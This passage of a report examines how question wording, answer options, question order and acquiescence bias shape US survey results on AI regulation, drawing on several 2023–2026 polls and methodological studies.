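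The AI Policy Institute's press release makes support look stronger. It says that a data centre gets "majority support once safety guardrails are attached", and that 72 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans would accept one. Those percentages come from a question in which the only alternative was a data centre without rules, so people who wanted no data centre could not say so. When they had that option, 47 percent of respondents chose a data centre with guardrails, short of a majority. The nine-point lead was only slightly larger than its margin of error, which is about eight points given the institute's stated margin. Democrats split evenly, 44 percent to 44 percent.

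A question with no rival option produced a figure close to the higher one. In a survey of 1,320 adult citizens from June 16 to July 19, 2026, 61 percent somewhat or strongly opposed a data center in their area, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply*. Perhaps people asked about a data center don't think of AI rules unless the pollster mentions them. They may also be thinking about electricity bills, water or noise, which none of the institute's options mentioned.

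### Paired statements and support/oppose questions in the same poll

The same poll had eight questions about federal oversight of AI. Five were forced choices between two approaches, and three asked whether people supported or opposed a proposal. The results in the table come from the AI Policy Institute's published questionnaire.

| Oversight option | Rival option | For oversight | Against | Not sure |
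|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory guardrails | No regulation | 78 | 8 | 14 |
| More safety review | Helping companies develop AI quickly | 69 | 19 | 12 |
| Formal review before release | Companies test their own models; government steps in mainly after problems | 68 | 20 | 12 |
| Required government review | Voluntary government review | 65 | 22 | 14 |
| Government-led standards | Company-led standards | 62 | 24 | 14 |
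| Bill requiring safety tests before release | None (support/oppose) | 71 | 13 | 16 |
| Formal review before release | None (support/oppose) | 65 | 19 | 15 |
| Government testing for national-security risks | None (support/oppose) | 59 | 23 | 18 |

Support for oversight averages 68 percent in the forced choices and 65 percent in the support/oppose questions. Without the "no regulation" pairing, the forced-choice average is 66 percent. The closest to a like-for-like comparison is the formal review, which got 68 percent as one half of a pair and 65 percent in a support/oppose question, a gap well within the margin of error.

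In the invented public at the start of this report, support fell by 20 points when paired statements replaced a support/oppose question. No comparable drop occurred here, probably because each of the institute's support/oppose questions already gave an argument from supporters and another from critics or opponents, such as that a formal review "could create red tape". Respondents therefore saw the opposing case in both formats.

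The alternative offered seems to matter more than the format. Among the five forced choices, support for oversight was lowest when the alternative was also a kind of safety policy. "No regulation" attracted 8 percent, while voluntary government review attracted 22 and company-led standards 24. The institute found similarly low support for no regulation elsewhere. AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* reports that guardrails beat no regulation by 81 to 6 in states with competitive Senate races and by 81 to 8 in toss-up House districts. Polling more people on guardrails versus no regulation will keep producing figures like these, but it won't show how many of the 81 percent want companies to regulate themselves.

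The institute calls its eight questions "framings" and concludes that support persists across them, but some ask about different policies, such as a government test for national-security risks and a law requiring safety reviews. The range from 59 to 78 percent therefore mixes the effect of wording with differences in policy. The institute says it used split samples for some topics, but its questionnaire doesn't show which respondents saw which version. The results are still good evidence that a majority of likely voters prefer some federal oversight to the alternatives offered, since oversight won by at least five to two on every question, but they are weaker evidence about how much wording matters.

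### Workers or tech profits

A pollster can also write a pair of statements so that one is hard to choose. A disputed example appears in *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a slide deck from Blue Rose Research, the polling firm of David Shor, a Democratic data analyst. On March 11, 2026, the firm asked 6,594 people from online panels which of two priorities should be more important to the government in managing the growth of AI.

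One option was to fund new jobs and basic benefits for workers who lose their jobs to AI, "even if that means limiting the amount that American tech companies can profit". The other was to give tech companies incentives to keep innovating so that America outcompetes the rest of the world, "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs". Fifty-eight percent chose the help for workers, 20 percent chose the incentives for companies and 22 percent were not sure. People who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 chose the help for workers by 50 percent to 24 percent.

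Both options have a benefit and a drawback, but the drawbacks are not comparable. The drawback of helping workers is that tech companies make less money, which many people would not consider a drawback at all. The drawback of helping companies is that Americans lose their jobs while tech companies profit. Company profits therefore count against the tech side in both statements. The pair also combines at least four issues: aid to workers, limits on profits, subsidies for innovation and competition with other countries. A government could easily help workers and subsidise research at the same time.

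The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, criticized the deck in *Polling as Propaganda* in March 2026. ITIF calls questions like this one "false and tendentious dichotomies" that assume a zero-sum conflict between workers and companies, when technology that raises productivity has generally raised living standards. It also argues that the deck is a Democratic messaging document. The last slide, on tests of more than a thousand videos, does report that populist messages about AI increase support for Democrats more than messages on other topics do.

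ITIF is right about the pair, but some of its other complaints don't hold up. It says the poll primed respondents by describing the economy as "already rigged for the elite". In the deck, that description appears in Blue Rose's summary for readers. The related question, in which 64 percent said things in America are rigged for the elite and 26 percent said they are mostly fair, comes from a different survey in December 2025, so it can't have influenced the March answers. ITIF would have had a stronger case against the March survey's questions about job losses, which might have made people think of unemployed workers, although the deck doesn't give the order of the questions.

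ITIF also accuses Blue Rose of burying its most balanced finding, that 44 percent were optimistic about the future development of AI and 41 percent pessimistic. That result is on the same slide as the one ITIF thinks Blue Rose overplayed, that 69 percent expected AI more intelligent than humans to be mostly harmful. ITIF doesn't mention another question on the slide, about the long-term impact of AI on society, on which 18 percent were optimistic and 39 percent pessimistic. The answers shown add up to 86 percent, so the slide apparently leaves out at least one option, perhaps a neutral one.

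ITIF, the critic, has donors with a stake in whether the public wants to limit tech profits. Its *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA among those that gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. That doesn't make its criticism of the question wrong, and anyone can check it against the wording. ITIF's preferred question, about the "frankly poor job" that governments do in helping displaced workers, would also need more neutral wording.

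There is also something to say for the Blue Rose question. It asks which priority is more important, which people can answer even if they want both. It gives the tech side an attractive argument, international competition, so the companies' case isn't a straw man. And the result doesn't depend entirely on tech profits. In the same survey, Blue Rose asked how the government should protect people from job losses caused by AI:

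- 54 percent wanted it to make sure that there are new jobs.
- 17 percent wanted it to give people money directly.
- 15 percent thought that it should not intervene.
- 14 percent were not sure.

So 71 percent chose some form of help when nobody's profits were at stake, although this question assumed that AI would put people out of work. The survey is therefore decent evidence that most Americans want the government to help workers who lose their jobs to AI, but poor evidence that they would give up American technological leadership to provide that help.

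Press coverage can make such a choice look even more lopsided than it was for respondents. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reported that the public "overwhelmingly favored workers". It quoted the statement about companies with its downside, but gave only the offer of help from the statement about workers, leaving out the limit on profits.

### Leaving out "not sure"

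Offering a "not sure" option can change the headline figure without changing the balance of opinion. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested this with 4,810 Americans from the online panel Prolific. Everyone got eight support/oppose questions on subjects such as abortion, the minimum wage and the estate tax. A random half could also answer "don't know", and everyone could skip any question.

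When "don't know" was an option, people gave no opinion 15 percent of the time. Without it, they skipped a question only 10 times out of 19,240, so almost nobody uses skipping to say "I don't know". Average support for the policies was 67.3 percent without the option and 58.8 percent with it, and majority support disappeared on three of the eight questions. One was the estate tax question, where most people supported repeal when "don't know" wasn't offered, but "don't know" was the most common answer (38.5 percent) when it was.

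But the balance between supporters and opponents hardly changed. Among people who gave an opinion, support differed by an average of about one point between the two groups, which could easily be chance. The largest difference was three points, on vaccine mandates. The balance did change among people who knew little about politics. On the estate tax, those without a "don't know" option split almost evenly on whether to keep the tax, while only 39 percent of those who had that option and still gave an opinion wanted to keep it.

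*The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, a 2002 study by Krosnick and colleagues, is the main source for the advice against offering a "no opinion" option. In its nine household survey experiments, people with the least education were the most likely to choose it. Krosnick and colleagues saw the option largely as an invitation to avoid thinking. Elkjær and Wlezien think this may be true of well-known issues, but that on obscure ones many people who say "don't know" mean it. AI policy probably includes both kinds of issue. Most people can say whether they are worried about AI, but few have considered whether the government's AI testing office should have a basis in law.

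Readers comparing polls can estimate the effect of a "not sure" option. If unsure people would divide in the same proportions as everyone else, dropping the option would turn 78 to 8 into 91 to 9, and the 47 to 38 result on data centres into 55 to 45, giving the institute its majority from the same public. If unsure people would instead choose at random, the two results would be 85 to 15 and 54.5 to 45.5. The same calculation can show that results are more alike than they look. Blue Rose's 58 percent for workers seems weaker than the institute's 66 percent for standards over a ban, but among people who took a side the shares are 74 and 76 percent.

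### The order of the two statements

Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues analysed 548 experiments from Gallup telephone surveys in which the order of two answers varied (*Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, 2007). When order affected the results, it usually favoured the answer people heard last. The effect was most common when the question was hard to understand, when the options were full sentences instead of words or phrases, when they were not mutually exclusive and when many questions had come before. Paired statements about AI policy often meet all of these conditions.

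On a screen, the first option tends to gain instead. Pollsters usually correct for this by showing the options in random order. Individuals may still favour the top option, but each statement benefits equally. In its June 2026 survey, Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether AI will lead to more or fewer jobs over the next 20 years. It rotated "more jobs" and "fewer jobs" and always kept "will not make much difference" and "not sure" at the end. Seventy-one percent expected fewer jobs and 5 percent expected more.

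The AI Policy Institute's questionnaire lists the option with more oversight second in all five of its oversight pairs. The institute says that it used "neutral ordering", which might mean that it rotated the options, but it doesn't say so. If every respondent did see the printed order, it probably lowered support for oversight slightly, because they were reading on a screen. An effect of a few points wouldn't matter for a result of 78 to 8, but it could for 47 to 38, where guardrails were also listed second.

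### How to write a fair pair

The rival statement should be a position that informed opponents hold. Few companies or politicians argue that AI developers should have no responsibilities at all, so offering "no regulation" as the alternative mostly identifies people who reject rules altogether. Pairing a proposed law with voluntary testing or company-led standards would better measure support for the law. Asking opponents of the policy to write or approve the rival statement would help, and would also make it harder for them to dismiss the result.

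The two statements should contain the same ingredients. If one has a reason, a danger or a cost, so should the other, and the costs should fall on people whom respondents care about to a similar degree. The simplest way to manage this is to leave the extras out. Blue Rose's question could become:

"Which should be the higher priority for the federal government?"

- "Helping workers who lose their jobs to AI"
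- "Helping American companies develop AI faster"
- "Both should have the same priority"
- "Neither should be a priority"
- "Not sure"

The pollster would rotate the top two options. A random half of the sample could see the same statements with matched drawbacks, for example higher taxes on AI companies in one and fewer jobs in the other. The difference between the halves would show how much of the 58 percent came from the clauses about profits.

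Options such as "both" also carry a risk, because either side can count the people in the middle as supporters. The institute offered three options on state regulation of AI. Twenty percent would let states set their own rules, 16 percent would not let them regulate AI, and 50 percent would let them regulate until Congress passes federal legislation. The institute adds the middle group to the 20 percent and reports that 70 percent want states to keep some authority. A supporter of a single national standard could add the same group to the 16 percent and say that 66 percent would have state rules give way once Congress acts. A follow-up question asking the middle group what should happen to state laws after a federal law passes would show which reading is closer to the truth.

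When a policy has several serious alternatives, comparing it with only one is not enough. The best feature of the institute's poll is that it compared the ban and the data centres with more than one alternative and published all the results. Readers could not rank the options otherwise. A pollster with a smaller budget could split the sample randomly into thirds and offer each third a different alternative. The published figure should then name the option that people turned down, as in "63 percent chose a temporary ban over no regulation".

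## How much support comes from people who would agree with almost anything?

When pollsters only ask whether people agree with a statement, their results don't include the alternative people rejected. In the 1970s, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked a national sample of Americans whether individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and about 60 percent agreed. When they asked a second random group whether social conditions were more to blame, 57 percent agreed. The two groups should have held much the same opinions, so some people must have been ready to agree with whichever statement they heard.

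Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with almost any statement, adds to apparent support whenever "agree" is the answer in favour of a policy. Krosnick and Presser report that across ten studies, an average of 52 percent of people agreed with a statement, while only 42 percent disagreed with its opposite. In seven studies that asked the same people about both statements, 22 percent agreed with both and 10 percent disagreed with both.

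### Why people agree with opposite statements

Some people may agree with a statement to be polite. Others may defer to the pollster, assuming that whoever wrote the statement knows the subject and had a reason for writing it. *Rewrite Agreement Scales to Eliminate Acquiescence*, a summary of the research by the polling company Researchscape, lists both motives.

Krosnick put more weight on low effort in a 1991 article that introduced satisficing to survey research. People tend to look first for reasons a statement might be true. A careful respondent then looks for objections, but a tired or bored one stops at the first good reason and agrees. Someone making even less effort agrees without thinking about the statement at all.

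The politeness and low-effort explanations both predict more acquiescence among people with less education, who may defer more to researchers and may find the questions harder. Politeness should matter less online, where there is no interviewer to please, but a bored person can agree as easily on a screen as over the telephone. Most polls on AI policy are online, so low effort is probably the bigger concern.

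But people can also agree with opposing statements because they find merit in both. In a survey of 1,202 adults from July 30 to August 7, 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation found that majorities were receptive to the argument that regulating AI may harm innovation, yet favoured five proposals for regulating it. A person can take an argument seriously and still favour the other side, so these answers are not a sign of carelessness.

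Criminologists have had a similar dispute about Americans who support seemingly opposed policies on crime. Some saw these people as pragmatists. *The Pragmatic American* examined whether acquiescence had produced the pattern instead, and warned that it can affect many kinds of question, not only agree/disagree ones, when all the statements in a set point the same way. Proposals in a list for regulating AI often do.

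### Estimating acquiescence from a reversed item

A reversed item states the opposite of the original statement. A pollster who asks about both can use simple algebra to estimate how many people agree regardless of content.

Suppose that a share *a* of respondents agree with everything. Among the rest, a share *s* really support the policy, and everyone else opposes it. Agreement with the original statement, *p*, and with the reversed one, *q*, will then be:

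p = a + (1 − a)s

q = a + (1 − a)(1 − s)

Adding the two lines makes *s* disappear:

p + q = 2a + (1 − a) = 1 + a

Suppose a share p of respondents agree with a statement and a share q agree with its reverse. The share who agree with anything is then a = p + q − 1, assuming everyone else agrees with exactly one of the two, and support among everyone else is s = (p − a)/(1 − a). If 70 percent agree with the statement and 45 percent agree with its reverse, 15 percent agree with anything, and corrected support is 55/85, or about 65 percent.

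Those figures mean that, of 100 people, 55 agree only with the original statement, 30 only with the reversed one, and 15 with both. The correction assumes that the 15 split in the same proportion as the other 85. If all 15 really favoured the policy, support would be 70 percent, and if none did, it would be 55 percent. People who acquiesce tend to have less education, so their opinions may well differ from other people's, and the formula can't account for this.

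The formula also assumes that nobody rejects both statements. If a share *d* does, the sum is 1 + a − d, and the formula underestimates acquiescence. In the averages Krosnick and Presser report, 22 percent of respondents agree with both versions and 10 percent disagree with both, so the formula would give 12 percent instead of 22. People who answer "not sure" also lower the sum.

The two statements also have to be exact opposites. "The government should regulate AI more" and "The government should regulate AI less" are not, because a person who likes the current rules would disagree with both. Finally, the formula treats acquiescence as all or nothing, but many people probably agree with anything that sounds reasonable and reject the rest.

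The table uses the same model to show how much agreement a poll would record at different levels of real support, and where acquiescence distorts the result most.

| Support among everyone else | Recorded if 8 percent always agree | Recorded if 15 percent always agree |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26 | 32 |
| 50 | 54 | 58 |
| 65 | 68 | 70 |
| 80 | 82 | 83 |

People who always agree add most to measured support for positions that few others hold. They add little to measured support for a popular policy, because most of them would have counted as supporters anyway.

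### "I support" and "I oppose"

One survey on AI policy included both a statement and its opposite. Between May and July 2023, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis surveyed 1,099 American adults from commercial online panels for a supplement to the Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey (*Public Opinion on AI Safety*, 2023). The supplement included the statement "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and a second one that was identical except that it began with "I oppose".

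Seventy-one percent agreed with the first statement and 37 percent with the second. The same people answered both, since *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) averaged each person's two answers into one score. Each percentage leaves out people who had no opinion on that statement, so the two may be based on slightly different groups.

The formula gives 71 + 37 − 100, or 8 percent who agree with anything. Excluding them, support is 63/92, or 68 percent, three points below the uncorrected 71 percent. Even if all of them really opposed slowing AI down, support would be 63 percent.

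The average scores allow a check that doesn't require excluding people without an opinion. On the scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), a consistent person who chose 6 for the "support" statement should choose 2 for the "oppose" statement, so the two averages should add up to 8. Bullock and colleagues report averages of 4.90 for "support" and 3.40 for "oppose", a total of 8.30. With this many respondents, chance would rarely move the sum by more than about 0.16. The excess amounts to 0.15 points of extra agreement on each statement. Removing it lowers the support score from 4.90 to 4.75, still well above the midpoint of 4.

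Some respondents may have misread the second statement rather than acquiesced. Most of the survey's other policy statements began with "I support", so a hurried reader could miss that this one began with "I oppose". If nobody acquiesced but 19 percent of respondents read "oppose" as "support", agreement with the second statement would also be 37 percent. The error would then be in the reversed statement, and the original 71 percent would need no correction.

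Based on the published totals, between 8 and 37 percent of people could have contradicted themselves by agreeing with both statements, depending on how many disagreed with both. Researchers could count them using the raw data, which are available with Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*.

The survey had no reversed versions of its statements about bans. Sixty-three percent agreed with "I support banning the development of artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans", and 64 percent agreed with a similar statement about a global ban on data centres large enough to train such systems. If the same 8 percent agreed with everything, excluding them would lower those figures to about 60 and 61 percent. Acquiescence on that scale can't explain why so many people supported a ban, but this doesn't show whether they would choose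 a ban over safety standards.

### Supporting several approaches at once

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the uncontrolled development of advanced AI, commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults that ran from September 29 to October 5, 2025. The polling firm Bryson Gillette recruited the respondents by text message and through a panel. The survey described "expert-level AI", which performs as well as skilled people across many tasks, and "superhuman AI", which far exceeds them. Respondents then rated arguments for and against developing each.

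For several approaches to AI development, respondents could say that they strongly or somewhat supported it, strongly or somewhat opposed it, neither supported nor opposed it, or were not sure. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports these results:

- 73 percent supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, and 12 percent opposed it.
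- About as many supported regulation "like pharmaceuticals with extensive testing before deployment".
- 64 percent supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) found large majorities for all four approaches. Heavy regulation had 73 percent support and a pause had 64 percent. Regulation like that for software ranked third, ahead of the pause, so at least 64 percent must have supported it. At least 37 percent of respondents (73 + 64 − 100) supported both heavy regulation and a pause, and at least 28 percent (64 + 64 − 100) supported both a pause and software-style rules.

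Supporting more than one of these approaches can be consistent, and the survey did not ask people to choose. Someone who wants a pause until AI is proven safe may want heavy regulation afterwards, and may also prefer it to the present situation. Software-style rules are harder to reconcile with a pause, but a person could still want one after the other, or think light rules are better than none.

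A separate question in the same survey is a better test because people had to choose one position. For expert-level AI, 17 percent said it should never be developed and 40 percent said it should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, a total of 57 percent. Another 22 percent took an intermediate position, and 17 percent accepted development through normal business processes or as fast as possible, though the summary in Bryson Gillette's report puts that last group at just under one in ten. For superhuman AI, 64 percent chose never or not until it is safe.

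Respondents could not approve of everything on that question, yet the 57 and 64 percent are close to the 64 percent who supported a pause. Few of the pause's supporters can therefore have been people who approve of whatever a pollster describes. The 73 percent for heavy regulation also makes sense if it was acceptable to most people who wanted AI held back and most of those in the middle. Respondents seem more likely to have wanted compatible policies than to have approved of everything they were asked about.

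Support for "unrestricted development" is harder to reconcile with support for regulation. Among people who work in AI or machine learning, 52 percent supported it, although heavy regulation was the approach they supported most. If 73 percent of them supported heavy regulation, as in the full sample, at least a quarter supported both. This group is probably a small part of the sample of 2,000, so its figures are imprecise.

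The same inconsistency appears among the 15 percent of adults who scored lowest on a test of what AI can already do. In this group, 39 percent supported unrestricted development, but when they had to choose one position, only 21 percent accepted development under current conditions for expert-level AI and 23 percent for superhuman AI. That drop of roughly half amounts to around 3 percent of the whole sample, too few people to matter much for the headline results.

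However, these low scorers did not approve of everything. Bryson Gillette asked whether each of 13 considerations was a good reason to develop expert-level AI or a good reason not to, and low scorers were less likely than high scorers to call 12 of them good reasons to develop it. For example, 68 percent of low scorers said this of curing diseases, compared with 91 percent of high scorers. Random answering would fit this pattern better than acquiescence, because it pulls every result towards the middle, lowering support for popular ideas and raising it for unpopular ones such as unrestricted development.

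Some respondents probably also misunderstood the answer options. Twenty-three percent said that the potential extinction of humanity was a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI. A few may have thought extinction too unlikely to count, but others presumably chose "bad" because extinction would be bad.

### The off switch and the other control statements

The three agree/disagree statements in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll were all worded in the same direction, and none had a reversed version. Two of them, on losing control of AI and on building systems smarter than humans, combined several ideas and got 84 and 82 percent agreement. The third was simpler: "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems." Eighty-six percent agreed, 6 percent disagreed and 9 percent were not sure.

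Agreement with the poll's three statements averaged 84 percent. Support for oversight averaged 68 percent in the five forced choices and 65 percent in the three support/oppose questions, and none of those eight results exceeded 78 percent.

Acquiescence alone cannot plausibly explain a gap of 16 to 19 points at this level of support. If real support were 65 percent, 54 percent of likely voters would have to agree with everything to produce 84 percent agreement. If it were 68 percent, half would. But in a poll of 1,000 adults on May 13–18, 2026, 35 percent agreed that "on balance, the benefits of AI outweigh the risks", 37 percent disagreed and 27 percent did neither, according to Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026). People who agree with everything therefore can't have made up more than 35 percent of that sample.

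The content of the questions probably explains more of the gap. An off switch sounds like an ordinary safety feature, and the statement named no agency, law or expense. The institute acknowledges in its report that the statement also did not specify a mechanism, which could be anything from cutting power to a data centre to withdrawing access to a model. The support/oppose questions described particular government programmes and told respondents what critics said about them. Opposition to these programmes averaged 18 percent, compared with 7 percent disagreement with the three statements, so the critics' arguments or the mention of government may have put some people off.

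If 8 percent of the institute's respondents agreed with anything, as the AIMS figures suggest, correcting for them would lower average agreement from 84 to about 83 percent. If 17 percent did, as the two statements on crime imply, it would fall to about 81 percent. These corrections are small because they assume that people who agree with anything hold the same views as everyone else. In the worst case, where all of the 17 percent opposed the idea, support would be 67 percent.

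Krosnick and Presser report an average gap of 14 points between agree/disagree and forced-choice questions, which is a rougher guide. Subtracting it from the three results leaves 72, 70 and 68 percent, close to the institute's other figures. That match may be a coincidence, since the 14 points come from studies of other subjects, and an average is weak evidence about statements that nearly everyone accepts.

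The institute could easily have added a reversed item, asking half its sample about the off switch and the other half whether "there is no need for a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems". Given the institute's weighting, the sum of the two agreement rates would have a margin of error of about six points. That is too wide to measure acquiescence precisely, but narrow enough to show whether a third of respondents would agree with both statements.

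### Respondents who make no effort

Bogus respondents in opt-in samples make the least effort, and their "yes" may reflect no opinion at all. A 2020 Pew Research Center study put their share at 4 to 7 percent in opt-in sources and about 1 percent in panels recruited from random home addresses.

People who would agree with almost anything can't create a large majority, but they can greatly inflate support for an unpopular idea. In Pew's 2021 comparison, 8 percent of opt-in respondents said "yes" to most questions. If such people made up the same share of another sample, they would raise measured support for an idea from 5 percent to about 13 percent. Surprising findings about small minorities therefore deserve the most suspicion. The risk is greater in small groups within a sample. Pew found that opt-in samples were especially inaccurate for young and Hispanic adults, and low scorers in the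 Future of Life Institute's survey were disproportionately young and Hispanic. Some of the apparent confusion in that group may therefore have come from people who weren't answering in earnest.

Pollsters usually try to find people who would agree with almost anything by using attention checks, which are questions that tell respondents which answer to give. The AI Policy Institute kept people who failed its checks in the sample and only reduced their weight. The checks also miss many people. In the 2020 study, 84 percent of bogus respondents passed an attention check.

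An attention check can even reward indiscriminate agreement. The one in the AIMS supplement was a long statement about the history of robots that ended by telling people to respond with "Agree", so someone who agreed with every statement without reading would have passed. The survey's questions about whether people had heard of various AI companies and systems were a better test. Pauketat and colleagues included three foils, such as "Talos Systems" and "Amari", to check the accuracy of the answers. These foils can identify respondents who say "yes" to everything, just as a reversed item can.

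### Replacing "agree" with specific answers

Many survey researchers recommend dropping the agree/disagree format in favor of item-specific answers, which describe the thing the question is about. The AIMS survey asked people how much they agreed that AI safety is one of the most important issues in the world. An item-specific version would ask "How important an issue is the safety of AI?" and offer answers from "extremely important" to "not at all important".

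The item-specific version has no statement to agree with, and it is easier to answer. With the original, people have to decide how important AI safety is and then work out how closely their view matches the statement. Someone who thinks AI safety is fairly important but far from the top of the list might disagree, and so would someone who thinks it doesn't matter at all. The item-specific version lets these two people give different answers.

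*Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Revilla and colleagues, 2010) tested the idea by asking people about the same topics in more than one format, which lets researchers estimate how much of the variation in answers comes from differences in opinion and how much from the format. Sociometric Research Foundation's *The Choice of Response Scales* concludes from these and similar experiments that item-specific scales are "much better" in most countries. Agree/disagree questions still did worse when they offered more than the usual five degrees of agreement.

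The American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey, adopted item-specific answers for some of its questions. In *Much ado about acquiescence*, Lelkes and Weiss (2015) compared these with agree-disagree answers on questions about whether people feel they have a say in politics, and found little sign that the item-specific answers were more valid or reliable. The advantage of item-specific answers may therefore depend on the questions.

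Questions with item-specific answers can still have one-sided wording. MITRE's *Harris AI Poll* asked 2,050 adults how far they agreed that "AI should be regulated to ensure adequate consumer protection". A pollster could instead ask "How much should the government regulate AI to ensure adequate consumer protection?" and offer answers from "much more than now" to "much less than now". Respondents could no longer agree out of habit, but the question would still present regulation as a way to protect consumers without mentioning its possible drawbacks for them.

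## Does support survive when the question names a price?

Pollsters can mention a drawback of regulation by adding a trade-off clause to a question. Majority support looks sturdier when respondents have been told of a drawback than when they have heard only about benefits. For instance, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, found that 86 percent of American adults supported independent safety standards for AI companies "even if it slows down AI development".

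But the clause "even if it slows down AI development" leaves open whether the standards would slow anything down, so people can support them because they expect no delay. Others may overlook the clause, as Menold's timings of two-part questions suggest some people do. Still others would welcome a delay. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report an AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. To someone in the 64 percent, the clause may be another reason to support the policy.

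The table shows two invented populations of 100 people each. In both, 80 people support safety standards when the question mentions no cost, and 70 support them when it includes the cost clause.

| Reaction to "even if it slows development" | Reluctant public | Untroubled public |
|---|---|---|
| Overlook the clause and support standards | 10 | 25 |
| Support standards and don't believe they would slow development | 10 | 20 |
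| Support standards and would welcome slower development | 15 | 20 |
| Support standards and regard slower development as a loss | 35 | 5 |
| Drop their support because of the cost | 10 | 10 |
| Oppose standards anyway | 20 | 20 |
| Measured support | 70 | 70 |

A campaigner could say that 70 percent of either public would accept slower AI in return for safety. But 35 people in the reluctant public would be giving up something they value, compared with only five in the untroubled public. If the pollster left the clause out for a random half of the sample, the results would show that it lowers support by ten points, but not which of the two publics had been polled. To find that out, the pollster would also have to ask whether people believe AI would slow down and whether they would mind.

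### Slower progress as the price

Fox News (2026) put a price on both sides. On May 15–18, its pollsters interviewed 1,002 registered voters, whom they had drawn at random from a national voter file, and asked what AI regulation should prioritise:

- "Protecting public interests, even if it slows innovation" (80 percent)
- "Promoting innovation, even if it increases risks to the public" (19 percent)

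Interviewers pressed anyone who wanted both to pick one, and almost nobody said "don't know". The downsides of the two options are far from equal. Slower innovation is an inconvenience to most people, while choosing the other option means endorsing more danger to the public.

A question that mentioned no downside got a similar result. *Trump and AI* (2026), a results sheet that names no sponsor, reports a September 15–16 survey of 1,007 likely voters in online panels. Asked which they prioritised most when it came to AI, 76 percent chose safety, 12 percent chose innovation and 11 percent were not sure. Among those who took a side, 86 percent chose safety, compared with 81 percent for the public interest in the Fox poll. The surveys differed in sample, date and wording, so this is only a hint that Fox's clauses changed few answers.

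Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, wrote a better-matched pair. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) contains the results of an online poll of 2,000 adults by the Bullfinch Group on September 6–11, 2025. Respondents chose which was more important:

- "To have more government oversight, even if it means slower AI progress" (54 percent)
- "To have faster AI progress, even if it means less government oversight" (23 percent)
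- Unsure (23 percent)

Choosing either option means giving up the benefit of the other, so neither side carries an extra penalty. Oversight still won by more than two to one, and by 57 to 24 among the 1,700 registered voters. Nearby questions may have raised its support, since the published results list this question after one about AI being used to develop weapons or blackmail people and another about making companies prove their systems safe.

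Gallup asked a similar question for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with American competitiveness in technology. The *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a digest by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, reports that 80 percent of adults wanted the government to keep its rules on data security and AI safety, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". In the same survey, 97 percent agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. The mention of slower development may account for part of the 17-point gap, but the wording also differed in other ways, and support of 97 percent had little room to rise.

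### China as the price

Politicians who oppose regulation warn more often that America will lose to China than that innovation will slow down. Whether that worries people depends on how much they care about being ahead, and polls differ on this too. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent of 2,000 people rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10, and 37 percent gave it a 10. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China. A 6 out of 10 is a weaker answer than "very important", so the two polls may reflect similar opinions.

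In interviews with 1,001 registered voters on December 12–15, 2025, Fox News (2025) asked what should be the top priority for American policy on AI development. Eighty percent chose "Careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States", and 19 percent chose "Rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations". The second option presents China as a reason to hurry, but the first states no downside to being careful, so a voter could choose it and assume that the United States would stay ahead anyway. The word "careful" also makes the first option hard to reject.

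The December and May polls both came out at 80 to 19, but the 80 percent seems to have included different people each time. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in May, 88 percent of voters aged 65 and over put the public interest first, compared with 66 percent of those under 30. For December, *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) lists voters under 30 among the groups more inclined to be careful and those 65 and over among the groups more inclined to speed. Older voters are apparently less bothered than younger ones by slower innovation and more bothered by losing a lead over China. The groups are small and the questions differed in many other ways, but a poll with an openly pro-speed sequence of questions also suggests this.

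That poll is America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024). The polling firm McLaughlin & Associates worked on it with Gingrich360, the company of the former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich, and surveyed 2,000 registered voters online on May 11–14, 2024. The questions came in this order:

1. Respondents said whether they preferred policies "that allow Americans to develop AI technology as quickly as possible" or policies "that put limits on its development". Sixty-six percent chose limits, 19 percent speed and 15 percent didn't know.
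2. They read that an American slowdown "could lead to" China and its Communist Party leading the world in AI. They then said which was the greater risk to Americans' safety. Forty-three percent chose China becoming the leader, 36 percent chose rapid development at home and 22 percent didn't know.
3. They said how much they trusted the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international limits on AI. Seventy-four percent had no trust in it.
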